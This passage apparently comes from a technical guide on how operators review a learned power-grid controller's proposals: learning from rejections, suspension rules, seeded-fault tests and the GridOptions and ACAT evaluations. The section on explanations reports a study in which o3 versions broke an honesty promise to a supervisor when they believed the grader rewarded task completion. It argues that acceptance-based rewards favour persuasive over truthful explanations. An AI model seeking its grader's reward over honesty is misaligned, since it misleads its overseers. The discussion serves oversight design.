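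The two methods produced very similar routes. Grammatopoulou and colleagues preferred pruning because they judged it less strenuous for the operator. They did not base this on operators' experience, since a program generated the warnings at random. Only reward shaping let an operator mark a neighbourhood as safe again, which matters when tests find no contamination. Any constraint that engineers add after a rejection therefore needs someone responsible for it and a condition for removing it.

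A constraint also needs the right scope. An engineer could respond to the rejected switching with a constraint that no switching may leave a line above its rating after a single failure. A broader rule, such as no switching at this substation, would also block the alternative that brings the line down to 93% and passes every failure case.

Changing the reward lets the controller weigh a risk against other goals, so the size of the penalty matters. Suppose engineers subtract the equivalent of €500 for each percentage point of loading above the rating after a single failure. The switching would lead to 118% loading, so its penalty is €9,000. The generation change has no penalty but costs €20,000, so the controller would still choose the switching. The penalty has to exceed about €1,111 a point (€20,000 ÷ 18) to reverse the choice.

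Experts can also correct the reward during training. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to set generators' output and voltage at low cost within the grid's limits. A language model regularly scored the controller's actions against operating rules written in ordinary language, and the training reward combined this score with one based on cost and physical limits. The system called in an expert when violations were severe or repeated, when scores stayed low, or when a score did not fit the physical result. The expert could correct the score or rewrite the scoring rules.

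On a simulated 30-bus grid, the controller broke 7.41% of the limits without the language model, 4.26% with it, and 2.53% when experts also corrected the scores. The corrections raised operating costs by about 10% compared with the language model alone. On a 118-bus grid, they reduced violations only from 9.33% to 8.29% and raised costs by about 25%. Tu and colleagues tested each controller on ten simulated days and generally used a single random seed, so chance may explain part of the smaller reduction on the 118-bus grid.

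### Training on reviewers' choices

When a reviewer rejects action a and chooses action b, engineers can treat the decision as a comparison. A common model gives the probability of this choice as

P(b over a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[R(b) − R(a)]))

R is the estimated value of an action, and β measures how reliably the reviewer picks the better of two actions. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the controller then learns to choose actions with a high R. If b's R is higher by 1 and β is 2, the reviewer chooses b 88% of the time. If β is only 0.2, the reviewer chooses b 55% of the time, so the choice carries little information.

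Singh and colleagues point out that a modification is especially informative because it shows the direction in which the reviewer wanted to change the action. A rejection followed by an automatic fallback is less informative. The operator of the overloaded line refused the switching but did not choose the generation change, so the record does not show that they preferred that change to every alternative.

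Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, train a controller on pairs of rejected and corrected actions. Before each action takes effect, a simulator predicts the voltages. If any would leave the permitted range, a correction module adjusts the capacitor banks and batteries. The system stores both actions and gives the rejected one the reward

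r_rejected = min{ r_a − p, r_b − Δ }

Here r_a and r_b are the rewards of the original and corrected actions, p is a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, and Δ is a minimum gap. Suppose the original action earns −2 because it wastes little power, and the corrected action earns −3. With p = 0.7 and Δ = 1, the original action's reward is reduced to −4. This is lower than −3, so the controller learns to choose the corrected action even though the ordinary reward favoured the original.

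Akter and Nazaripouya then switched off the corrections and tested the controller over 50 simulated days on a 13-node network. The controller caused no voltage violations, while a similar one trained without the corrections violated the voltage limits at 0.41% of the measured points. The method adds several kinds of guidance at once, so this comparison does not show how much storing rejected actions helped.

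The "human" in this system is software that imitates an operator, and it rejects only actions whose faults a simulator can predict. Real operators would also reject actions because of a storm or a maintenance crew. Their rejections would contain more information but be less consistent.

Some researchers replace human choices with a language model's. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) learned a reward this way, and its training discarded an average of 44% of the model's labels. A language model can label many cases with little human effort, but its labels can account for the maintenance crew only if someone has put the crew in the record.

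Control rooms were still far from this kind of learning in 2025. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes the recommendations of TenneT's GridOptions as one-directional. Leyli-abadi and colleagues include learning from the operator in their framework, but report that methods for operators and the tool to learn from each other still need development.

### Inconsistent reviewers

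Rejections are noisy labels because reviewers can be inconsistent. In MUFASA, air traffic controllers rejected 23.8% of their own solutions when these were disguised, and most of those in MAHALO were too inconsistent for a network to imitate individually. Acceptances can be just as uninformative. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them.

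They propose giving skilled reviewers more weight by letting β rise with skill. Their software estimates skill from how well the current reward model predicts a person's choices, uses those weights to improve the reward model, and repeats. This can go wrong when only one reviewer notices a fault in the model. That reviewer's rejections are hard to predict, so the software may rate them as unskilled and discount the objections most needed to correct the model. It may also give more weight to a reviewer who accepts everything, because that reviewer's choices are easy to predict.

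Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular, and would check the finished model against patients' outcomes. They also warn that skilled reviewers may share a bias, which the weighting would strengthen. Their framework comes from work in a live deployment, but they have not yet reported validating its predictions. A control room has too few operators to estimate skill this way with much confidence. It can instead measure their reliability on cases where engineers have independently established the answer.

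### The outcome nobody observes

The record of the overloaded line includes what happened after the generation change, but nobody can observe what the rejected switching would have done. The neighbouring line stayed in service, so the switching would probably have worked that day at almost no cost. The rejection was still sound, because the operator had to allow for that line failing. If engineers judged rejections only by what happened later, they would train the controller to take risks that usually end well.

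A simulator can estimate what a rejected action would have done, as in Akter and Nazaripouya's system, but any error in the simulator's model then enters the training data. The record should therefore mark simulated outcomes separately from measured ones. Measured outcomes are also a biased sample, because they come only from actions that reviewers accepted.

The gap widens once a controller has learned from a rejection. If it stops proposing an action, reviewers no longer see that action and cannot show that the lesson was wrong. Singh and colleagues warn that all the usual indicators can then look healthy, with few overrides and a consistent model, while the system fails in an important minority of cases. They recommend occasionally bringing back proposals that the system has stopped making and checking them against cases held out of training. A grid company can do this in a simulator,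 without showing an operator a doubtful action during an emergency.

### Explanations that win acceptance

Rewarding the controller whenever reviewers accept a proposal, an obvious way to learn from them, also rewards persuasion. In the earlier invented example, explanations raised total acceptances by 19 but doubled the number of unsound proposals accepted. With one point for each acceptance, the explanations would increase the controller's reward by 19 points.

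Experiments on language models show that training can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that had no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each model then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

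A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend on some coding tasks. The behaviour is hard to detect in ordinary use because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

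The study tested only language models, so applying this result to infrastructure controllers is an inference. The inference is strongest for systems in which a language model writes the explanations and learns from reviewers' decisions. A small network that sets switches has no concept of a reviewer, but if it is rewarded for acceptance and can influence its explanations, training will still favour explanations that reviewers accept, whether or not they are true.

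Engineers can reduce this risk by leaving reviewers' acceptance out of the reward and training the policy on the sorted causes of rejections instead. Woods and colleagues propose using human interaction to improve both a controller's decisions and its explanations. It is safer to train explanations on whether they pass a faithfulness test than on whether they convinced the reviewer.

### Suspending the controller

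The operator on shift should be able to suspend the controller without waiting for an engineer to sort the rejections. The shift supervisor can extend the suspension to later shifts. A named engineer who did not develop the controller should decide whether to bring it back, because the operators may not know whether anyone has corrected the fault.

Different patterns call for different responses:

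- If the controller proposes an unsafe action that the safety filter also allows, block that kind of action immediately.
- If several teams reject the same kind of action for the same reason, block it until an engineer has sorted the cases.
- If explanations repeatedly fail the faithfulness test, stop displaying them, and suspend any proposals that reviewers cannot judge without them.
- If confirmed unsafe proposals become more frequent than in testing, suspend the whole controller.

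The last rule needs a numerical threshold. Suppose 1% of proposals were unsafe in testing and the controller makes 100 proposals every ten days. If nothing has changed and errors are independent, four or more unsafe proposals will occur in only about 2% of ten-day periods, so a threshold of four would cause a false alarm about once every 18 months. The count should include unsafe proposals that reviewers accepted, which engineers can find by checking accepted proposals.

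Organisations that use high-risk systems in the EU will be legally required to monitor them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk as the AI Act defines it, they will have to suspend its use and promptly inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes a temporary intervention from an emergency stop. Some truck drivers switch off a braking assistant when cars join the motorway in front of them, then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann recommends a button that pauses the assistant and restarts it automatically. A similar pause would suit a grid controller that has to avoid one substation while a crew works there. An automatic restart would be dangerous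 after a suspected fault, because the fault may still be there when the pause ends.

### Why a corrected controller needs new tests

Herrmann argues that if people keep making the same intervention, the system needs a permanent change, and human experts should be involved before the change is complete. Everyone who uses the system also needs to know about the change, because it affects people who did not ask for it.

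Retraining can change decisions unrelated to the rejections. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so a correction for one substation can alter what the controller does at another. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, the experts' corrections made the controller safer but more expensive to run. Even a new constraint can have side effects, such as leaving the controller with no permitted action in a rare emergency.

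After engineers correct a controller, they also need to test its explanations again. If a control room explains the controller with a separate decision tree, the tree describes the old policy until engineers rebuild it. Operators may also keep watching for a fault that engineers have corrected and miss a new one.

Grammatopoulou and colleagues' software retrained in every time window of 30 leak records. A control room that worked this way would often run an untested policy. It is safer to keep the policy fixed during operation, collect the sorted rejections, and use them to retrain a separate copy that takes over only after passing its tests.

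## Testing the review arrangement before and during use

A retrained controller must pass its tests before it takes over, but those tests cover only the controller. Whether a bad action reaches the equipment also depends on the reviewer, the explanation, the time available and the fallback, so control room staff have to test these together with the controller. They can do this in a simulator before the system goes live, and through monitoring and drills afterwards.

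### What to measure

A test needs proposals that engineers have already classified as sound or unsound. Two error rates then follow:

false acceptance rate = unsound actions accepted ÷ all unsound actions proposed

false rejection rate = sound actions rejected ÷ all sound actions proposed

If a reviewer modifies an action, engineers should judge the modified version. If a reviewer doesn't answer, the result depends on what the system does by default.

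*Decision time* runs from when a proposal appears until the reviewer answers. The useful figure is the share of reviews that leave time for the fallback, which on the 15-minute line means reviews of up to 6 minutes 40 seconds. For comparison, *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that grid rules allow North American operators 15 minutes to resolve the most serious violations, which could lead to instability or cascading outages.

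*Workload* is the effort a review takes. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. Reviewers may not notice what they neglected while reviewing, so testers should also count the alarms elsewhere that they answered late.

The last measure is the *outcome after the fallback*, the state of the system and the cost once everything that followed the decision has taken effect. If an operator correctly rejects the switching but the generation change finishes two minutes late, the line still disconnects. Testers therefore have to keep the simulation running after the reviewer answers.

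### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

In an invented example, a learned controller proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. Reviewers catch 80 of the bad actions but also reject 24% of the sound ones, about the rate at which air traffic controllers in MUFASA rejected their own disguised solutions.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Sound actions | 7,524 | 2,376 | 9,900 |
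| All actions | 7,544 | 2,456 | 10,000 |

The acceptance rate is about 75%. Someone who rejected 2,456 proposals at random would have the same acceptance rate but would catch only about 25 of the bad actions. The rate also doesn't show that only 80 of the 2,456 rejections, or 3.3%, were correct. Reviewers who learn that 97% of their rejections were unnecessary may well start to accept more proposals, including more of the bad actions.

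Whether this review is worthwhile depends on the costs of bad actions and fallbacks. Suppose a bad action costs 100 units if it takes effect, and each fallback costs 1 unit more than a sound action would have. Without review, the 100 bad actions cost 10,000 units. With review, the 20 missed bad actions cost 2,000 units and the fallbacks cost 2,456, for a total of 4,456. If each fallback instead costs 5 units more, the fallbacks cost 12,280 and the total rises to 14,280, so the company would do better without review.

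The break-even cost of a fallback, F, is the one that makes the two totals equal:

2,000 + 2,456F = 10,000

F = 8,000 ÷ 2,456 ≈ 3.3

In general, F equals the harm from a bad action multiplied by the share of rejections that are correct, here 100 × 3.3%. A company can therefore make review more worthwhile by finding a cheaper fallback or reducing needless rejections, even if reviewers catch no more bad actions.

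At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews also take 500 hours of reviewers' time. With the cheaper fallback, review saves 5,544 units, or about 0.55 units per proposal, so it is worthwhile only if three minutes of an operator's time costs less than that. The calculation also assumes that every fallback works, and it uses an average harm of 100 units, which could come from 99 trivial errors and one blackout. A company might reasonably pay more than 0.55 units per review to avoid the blackout.

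### Skill and caution

Reviewers may reject many sound actions because they can't tell them from bad ones, or because they reject whenever they have a slight doubt. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems and search for cues that something is wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

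d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

H is the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches, and FA is the share of sound actions that the reviewer rejects. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The higher d′ is, the better the reviewer tells bad actions from sound ones. c is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to reject and negative when the reviewer rejects readily. In the example, H is 0.80 and FA is 0.24, so d′ is 1.55 and c is −0.07, which means that these reviewers have moderate skill and almost no tendency to favor accepting or rejecting.

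The same paper gives the best threshold for a decision. In terms of control actions, it is

β* = (sound actions ÷ bad actions) × (cost of rejecting a sound action ÷ saving from rejecting a bad one)

A reviewer should reject an action only if the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a bad action as from a sound one. When a fallback causes a loss of 1 unit, β* is 99 × (1 ÷ 99), which equals 1, so a reviewer who favors neither approval nor rejection is close to ideal. When the loss is 5 units, β* rises to 99 × (5 ÷ 95), or about 5.2.

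With the same skill and this stricter threshold, the reviewers would catch only about 38 of the bad actions but would reject only about 325 of the sound ones. The total cost would be about 8,000 units, compared with 14,280 at their present threshold and 10,000 without review. When the fallback is expensive, reviewers may therefore need stronger evidence before rejecting an action, although a company might find it intolerable to let 62 bad actions through. The result also depends on the theory's assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for real evidence such as a single red figure for a failure case.

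### A simulator test with seeded faults

A *seeded fault* is a deliberately wrong action or explanation that testers insert to see whether the reviewer catches it. To find out what explanations contribute, testers have to vary the action and the explanation separately, and show some proposals without an explanation:

| | No explanation | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
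| Sound action | How often do reviewers reject good actions unaided? | Does the explanation prevent needless rejections? | Does a bad explanation make reviewers refuse a good action? |
| Unsound action | How often do reviewers accept bad actions unaided? | Does the explanation help reviewers find the fault? | Does the explanation hide the fault? |

For the overloaded line, the unsound action could be the switching that leads to 118% if the neighbouring line fails, and the sound action could be the alternative that passes every failure case. One unsound explanation could give only the 94% figure. Another could name a substation that the action doesn't affect, or rank an input as important when the controller hardly used it.

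Explanations have improved the review if the second column has fewer false acceptances than the first and no more false rejections. Most of the air traffic and nuclear experiments included no deliberately bad advice, so their results do not allow this comparison.

Testers should tell operators that some proposals will be faulty, but not how many or which. Each operator should see a given scenario only once, randomly assigned with or without an explanation, because people solve a problem faster the second time. The scenarios should also include other work, such as phone calls and unrelated alarms, because an operator with nothing else to do will review more carefully than one on a real shift.

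For every fault a reviewer misses, the testers should check whether the display contained any sign of it. Training reviewers to look more carefully will not help if the failure cases were not on the screen, and a longer explanation will probably not help if they were shown in red and the reviewer did not look.

Omissions may be especially hard to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the errors where the system reported something absent from the video, but only 40% of those where it left out something present. Assessing teaching videos is very different from running a grid, but leaving failure cases out of an explanation is also an error of omission, so a test should include several explanations with this flaw.

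The EduPanel experiment also recorded whether the experts disagreed with an output separately from whether they changed their own ratings. A control-room test needs to record operators' doubts about a proposal separately from their decision to accept or reject it, because an operator may notice a fault and still accept the proposal.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

If half the proposals in a test are faulty, reviewers will be more suspicious than they are at work. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although the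 researchers had told them that 10% were cancerous.

When Epping and colleagues took the majority view of seven students for each image in that condition, the miss rate was higher than for individuals. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong. This is a reason to let any one reviewer stop an action rather than have several reviewers vote on it.

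The students were not experts and were judging cell images rather than switching plans, so the 51.1% does not transfer to control rooms. The direction of the effect probably does. In the earlier example, only 1% of the actions were bad. A realistic test at that rate would need 6,000 proposals to include 60 seeded faults, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take 300 hours. At a rate of 10%, the test would need 600 proposals and 30 hours. Most companies will have to choose something like the 10% test and treat the resulting catch rate as optimistic.

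Practice with feedback may reduce the effect. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept 20% of the cells in the main task cancerous and varied only the images for which people were told the right answer. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. But the balance of errors also shifted, so a control room that trains its reviewers this way should check whether they reject more sound actions too. If the fallback is expensive, those extra rejections could cost more than the training saves.

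### How many faults a test needs

Operators who catch all 60 seeded faults could still have a true miss rate of 3% or 4%. If they miss each fault independently with probability p, the chance that they miss none is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. The test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. When operators miss no faults, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of seeded faults.

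One miss in 60 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 7.7%. To show that the rate is below 1%, operators would have to catch 299 faults in a row. The limits are wider for each kind of fault. If the 60 faults are split evenly among bad switching actions, false readings, misleading explanations and omissions, operators who catch all 15 false readings could still have a true miss rate of 18% for false readings.

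Comparing review arrangements requires a larger number of test faults. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of faults without explanations and 80% with them. Testers need about 290 faults in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. They also need enough operators, because results from only three people would mostly reflect those three people's abilities, even with 290 faults.

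A small test can be useful if it finds a problem. If four of six operators accept a switching action that would overload a second line, the company can tell that the display needs work without knowing the precise miss rate. But a test with no misses needs a large sample before anyone relies on it.

### The GridOptions evaluation

Viebahn and colleagues evaluated GridOptions, TenneT's tool for comparing switching plans, with all eight of its users at the time, all senior operators. Each operator had an individual session in the control room, first filling in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance and then working through 11 small tasks that covered the steps of using the tool. The researchers recorded whether the operator completed each task alone, with help or not at all.

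Three of the eight then took part in a second session, where they worked freely on larger tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first session and one who had done less well, to see whether familiarity made a difference.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
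| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Consistency between users | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four completed everything without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The three operators in the recordings followed the steps the designers had expected, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to change.

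The evaluation is good evidence that these operators can use the tool. All eight took part in the first session, so its results don't come only from the most enthusiastic users. The moderate trust score is also informative, because it shows that the operators did not simply give high marks to everything. They had little familiarity with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them.

The usability score has a narrower basis, since it comes from three operators, two of whom the researchers had selected for their skill. It measures how easy they found the tool to use, and a tool can be just as easy to use when its best-looking plan is wrong. The workload score of zero comes from the same three operators, in sessions without the pressure of an emergency.

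Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never gave a less than ideal solution during the test, so the test cannot show whether operators would detect one. They suggest testing this next, along with more stressful conditions and recovery from mistakes. The study also did not compare the tool with the operators' previous way of working. As its designers intended, the study gives TenneT a baseline for comparing later versions.

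### The contingency-tool evaluation

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed a broader method and tried it on ACAT, an early prototype that recommends remedies for the limit violations that losing a component would cause. ACAT combines a neural network with an algorithm that searches for corrective actions. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which took place in a replica of a utility's control room.

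The method measures completion time and gives two penalty scores. The *action penalty* grows with the number and size of the changes the operator makes to the grid. The *system penalty* grows with the limit violations that remain afterwards. A chest sensor records variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. After each scenario, the participant answers questions about workload and trust, and an interviewer asks what went wrong.

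Only one person took part in the evaluation reported in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which attributes this to the time commitment and COVID-19 safety precautions. The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience in real-time control room operation. He solved seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid, each with and without ACAT.

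He found that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and he often ignored the tool. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, but operators know substations by name. It also too often recommended cutting off customers, and it left out common remedies such as switching lines. In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the written operating procedures on every aspect of trust in the questionnaire. His performance did not differ significantly with and without the tool.

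A test with one participant can reveal that a display uses the wrong names, and developers can correct them before testing with a dozen operators. But one person's results cannot show how often operators in general would follow the tool or how much their performance varies. Wenskovitch and colleagues planned a larger study with several engineers.

The trial also shows how easily practice can distort a comparison. In one scenario, the participant took 591 seconds on his first attempt and 194 on his second, both without ACAT. On his third attempt, he had ACAT available but entered the solution from memory, and the recorded time was zero. Someone who looked only at the times might have attributed the drop to zero to ACAT.

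In another scenario, he found a complete remedy in the simulator that operators use to try out actions, but carried out only part of it on the simulated live grid because he was confident this would be enough. The system penalty was zero for the complete remedy and 78.99 for the part he carried out. A test that ended with his choice of remedy would have recorded a success.

His slowest run with ACAT available took 918 seconds, just over 15 minutes. Operators have less time than that for the most serious violations, though this scenario may not have involved one.

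ACAT's questionable advice arose naturally, and nobody had classified the recommendations as sound or unsound in advance, so the trial does not provide a false acceptance rate. The participant's refusal to cut off customers still suggests that an expert can resist advice that conflicts with normal practice. The trial compared advice with no advice, so it cannot show what an explanation would have added.

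*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similarly designed study for nuclear plant staff. Participants would decide whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios, some of which would show a model's recommendation on the screen. The researchers would record speed and accuracy, but their primary measure would be participants' confidence, and they treat higher confidence as a sign of better decisions. Because a wrong recommendation can also raise confidence, accuracy would be a better primary measure, provided that some of the recommendations were wrong.

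### Monitoring the review in service

Once the system is in use, nobody knows the right answer for most proposals, so a control room must rely on indirect signs. Besides the catch rate for inserted errors, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking review time and how often reviewers override the system or pass a case to someone else. They are concerned about *calibration debt*, their term for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. The gap can grow because people who see a system get most things right have many reasons to trust it and few reminders to check it.

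A reviewer might begin to trust a model too readily after checking it once. Walker and colleagues surveyed 32 people at a nuclear engineering conference about a maintenance tool. One respondent would investigate the first time the model contradicted them and would be more willing to accept its output after that, but one correct answer is weak evidence that later answers will be correct.

A change in the acceptance rate is a reason to investigate. To interpret the change, engineers also need to know what share of seeded faults reviewers catch in regular tests and what share of a random sample of accepted actions is unsound.

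| Acceptance rate | Seeded faults caught | Unsound actions among those accepted | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Steady or fewer | The controller has improved, or reviewers make fewer needless objections |
| Rises | Fewer | More | Reviewers are checking less |
| Steady | Steady | More | The controller makes more errors, or errors of a new kind |
| Falls | Steady | Steady or fewer | Reviewers have become more cautious, or conditions have become unusual |

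Small changes in the monthly acceptance rate may be due to chance. With 300 proposals a month and a true rate of 75%, the monthly figure will often vary by up to 5 percentage points in either direction. It is better to compare several months, and to look at each kind of action separately, because a rise for one kind can cancel out a fall for another.

If the median review falls from three minutes to 20 seconds over a year, operators may have learned to recognise familiar proposals, as TenneT's do with their fixed shortlist of plans, or they may have stopped reading. To help tell which, engineers can time how long a practised operator needs to read the table of failure cases. If that takes 15 seconds, an operator who approves after five has not read the whole table. Engineers can also use tests to compare how long operators spend on sound and unsound proposals. Operators who slow down for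 the unsound ones are probably still looking at the content.

Drills test parts of the arrangement that routine work seldom uses. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend inserting controlled faults into realistic work to see whether the whole system detects, contains and recovers from them. For the overloaded line, the instructor could have the operator reject the switching at the last permitted moment, seven minutes after the overload begins, and time the generation change. If it takes nine minutes instead of eight, the line disconnects in the simulator, and the company learns that the real deadline for a rejection is six minutes. In other drills, the operator could leave the proposal unanswered, the second switching action could fail its safety check, or the learned controller could stop working.

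A company should repeat the drills and the seeded-fault tests after it changes the policy, the explanations, the display or the fallback. It should also decide beforehand which results would trigger the suspension rules, because a poor result is easy to explain away once the system is in everyday use.

### Seeding faults in live operation

Airports have long tested reviewers during real work. In *threat image projection*, software inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests from 728 officers at one European airport. The target was to insert an image into 2.9% of bags.

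Officers who detected more projected images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them, so the method measures something relevant. But it overstates the officers' performance, because they detected a larger share of the projected images than of the real items. Earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite found that about a third of the projected images at one airport looked unrealistic. The detection rate rose over the four years, perhaps because officers became more skilled or because they came to recognise the images. A grid company that reused the same few seeded faults would also find it hard to tell which of these explained an improvement.

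The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) regulates the method. The version in force in January 2020, which later amendments have replaced, contained several safeguards that a control room could adapt:

- the projection must not impair the normal working of the equipment;
- the officer gets no warning, but a message reveals the test after the officer has responded or failed to respond;
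- only authorised people can manage the system, and a named administrator is responsible for its configuration;
- the system can store each officer's results for at least 12 months.

At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, an officer who detected a projected item had to inspect the same bag again without it, so the test did not replace the real check.

Live seeding is riskier on a power grid than in baggage screening, where a projected bomb is only a picture. A seeded switching action could overload a real line if the operator accepted it and the system carried it out. The software must therefore stop every seeded action from reaching the equipment, and engineers have to test that block first. Rejecting a seeded action must not start a real fallback either, because changing generation for a test could cost €20,000.

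Reviewing a fake proposal also takes operators' time away from the real grid. The system should insert a faulty test proposal only when no real one is waiting, and withdraw it at once if an alarm sounds. Live tests will then measure only how well operators review in quiet periods, so reviews during disturbances have to be tested in a simulator. Live tests are safer in day-ahead planning, because staff have hours to reveal the fault before anyone acts on the plan.

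Testers should never falsify the measurements on an operator's screen. An operator who sees a false reading may respond with an action that the test software does not block, or pass the reading on to a neighbouring control room. The faulty-sensor case should therefore be tested only in the simulator. Live tests should change only the proposal and its explanation.

The company should tell operators that it plants faults, what it records and who sees the results, but not when a test will come. Keeping the practice secret would damage trust in the whole display once someone found out. Operators who expect an occasional fault also have a reason to keep looking.

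The results are a poor basis for judging individuals. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 events per officer for a modestly reliable score, and more than 200, averaged over the whole study, for one reliable enough to have consequences such as compulsory retraining. If a control room with ten proposals a day seeded faults at the airport's rate, it would have about 106 seeded faults a year, or 21 for each of five teams. Each team would need nearly five years to reach 100, and by then engineers would probably have retrained the controller several times. The company can pool the results to judge the arrangement as a whole, and use missed faults for discussion and practice.

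Operators may also start to assume that a strange proposal is only a test. Buser and colleagues raise a related concern that airport officers may believe a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected test item. Operators therefore have to treat every proposal as real until the system identifies it as a test, and if a rejected proposal was not a test, its fallback has to start immediately.
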